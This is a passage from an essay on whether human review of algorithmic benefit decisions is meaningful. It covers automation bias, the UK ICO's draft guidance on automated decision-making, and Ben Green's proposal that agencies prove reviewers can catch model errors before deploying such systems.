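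Separate review staff would not have to overrule their own earlier decisions or those of close colleagues. But they could defer to the model just as much if they saw the same score under the same time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ensuring that overriding the model does not harm staff's careers where managers measure them by their output, and including cases where the model is known to be wrong in training. The agency should repeat its tests after any such change, because the effect may fade. The book cites a study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

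According to Green, explanations have not improved people's use of algorithmic predictions, and they can increase trust even in wrong recommendations. He also cites a study in which making a model more transparent left people less able to spot its errors. Training reduces some kinds of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Even if explanations do little for reviewers, claimants still need them to know what to dispute.

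### The UK Information Commissioner's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on when a human's part in a decision is "meaningful". According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
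- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the person did.

The draft distinguishes human *involvement* before a decision from human *intervention* after it. People can demand intervention only if there was no meaningful involvement. An official who defers to the model but meets the criteria for involvement on paper could therefore let a wrong decision through and also remove the person's right under these provisions to have it reviewed. Other appeal rights would remain.

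Some rules-based systems may fall outside the provisions. According to the draft, software that only applies a simple rule that a human has set does not make a decision of its own. The draft does cover software that uses profiling to decide whether someone gets a benefit and how much they get.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets similar criteria for intervention and says that reviewers should have all the relevant data the system used and consider any new evidence. It also tells organisations to monitor the results, because frequent changes on review may mean the system has a problem. This is good advice, but infrequent changes are not reassuring, as the example of Team A shows. The criteria cover what reviewers can do and should consider, but none sets a minimum share of errors they must catch.

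In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations still apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

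The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the timetable on the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on the subject, and courts will have to take that code into account. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

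### Green's case for proof before use

Green thinks that if officials trust a model so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly, they should improve the model or stop using it instead of requiring frequent overrides. He makes a similar objection to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence.

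Green also argues that human oversight lets senior officials shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use it.

He proposes instead that an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright and leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or wholly to humans. If an agency plans to have people use an algorithm, it would need evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system after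 launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

One reasonable objection is that a long approval process could delay a tool that makes better decisions than the staff it would assist, and people would meanwhile suffer from the existing errors. Green replies that an agency can reform its decisions in other ways while it waits. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, but doubts it would fully solve the problem. The results from Allegheny County suggest that some staff can already catch a useful share of a model's mistakes.

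Most of his evidence also concerns people who use an algorithm to make the initial decision. A reviewer on appeal may do better, because the claimant can point directly to the refuge letter. This is a good reason to test appeal reviewers separately, with the claimant's objection in the file, but not a reason to assume they will pass.

Green's demand for evidence need not delay a review route much. Before launch, an agency could give its reviewers 150 files with planted errors and 150 without. At two hours a file, this would take 600 hours, or about four months of one person's work. If the reviewers corrected only a quarter of the errors, the agency would know, before any real claimant asked for review, that its promise of human review was not yet a good reason to use the model.
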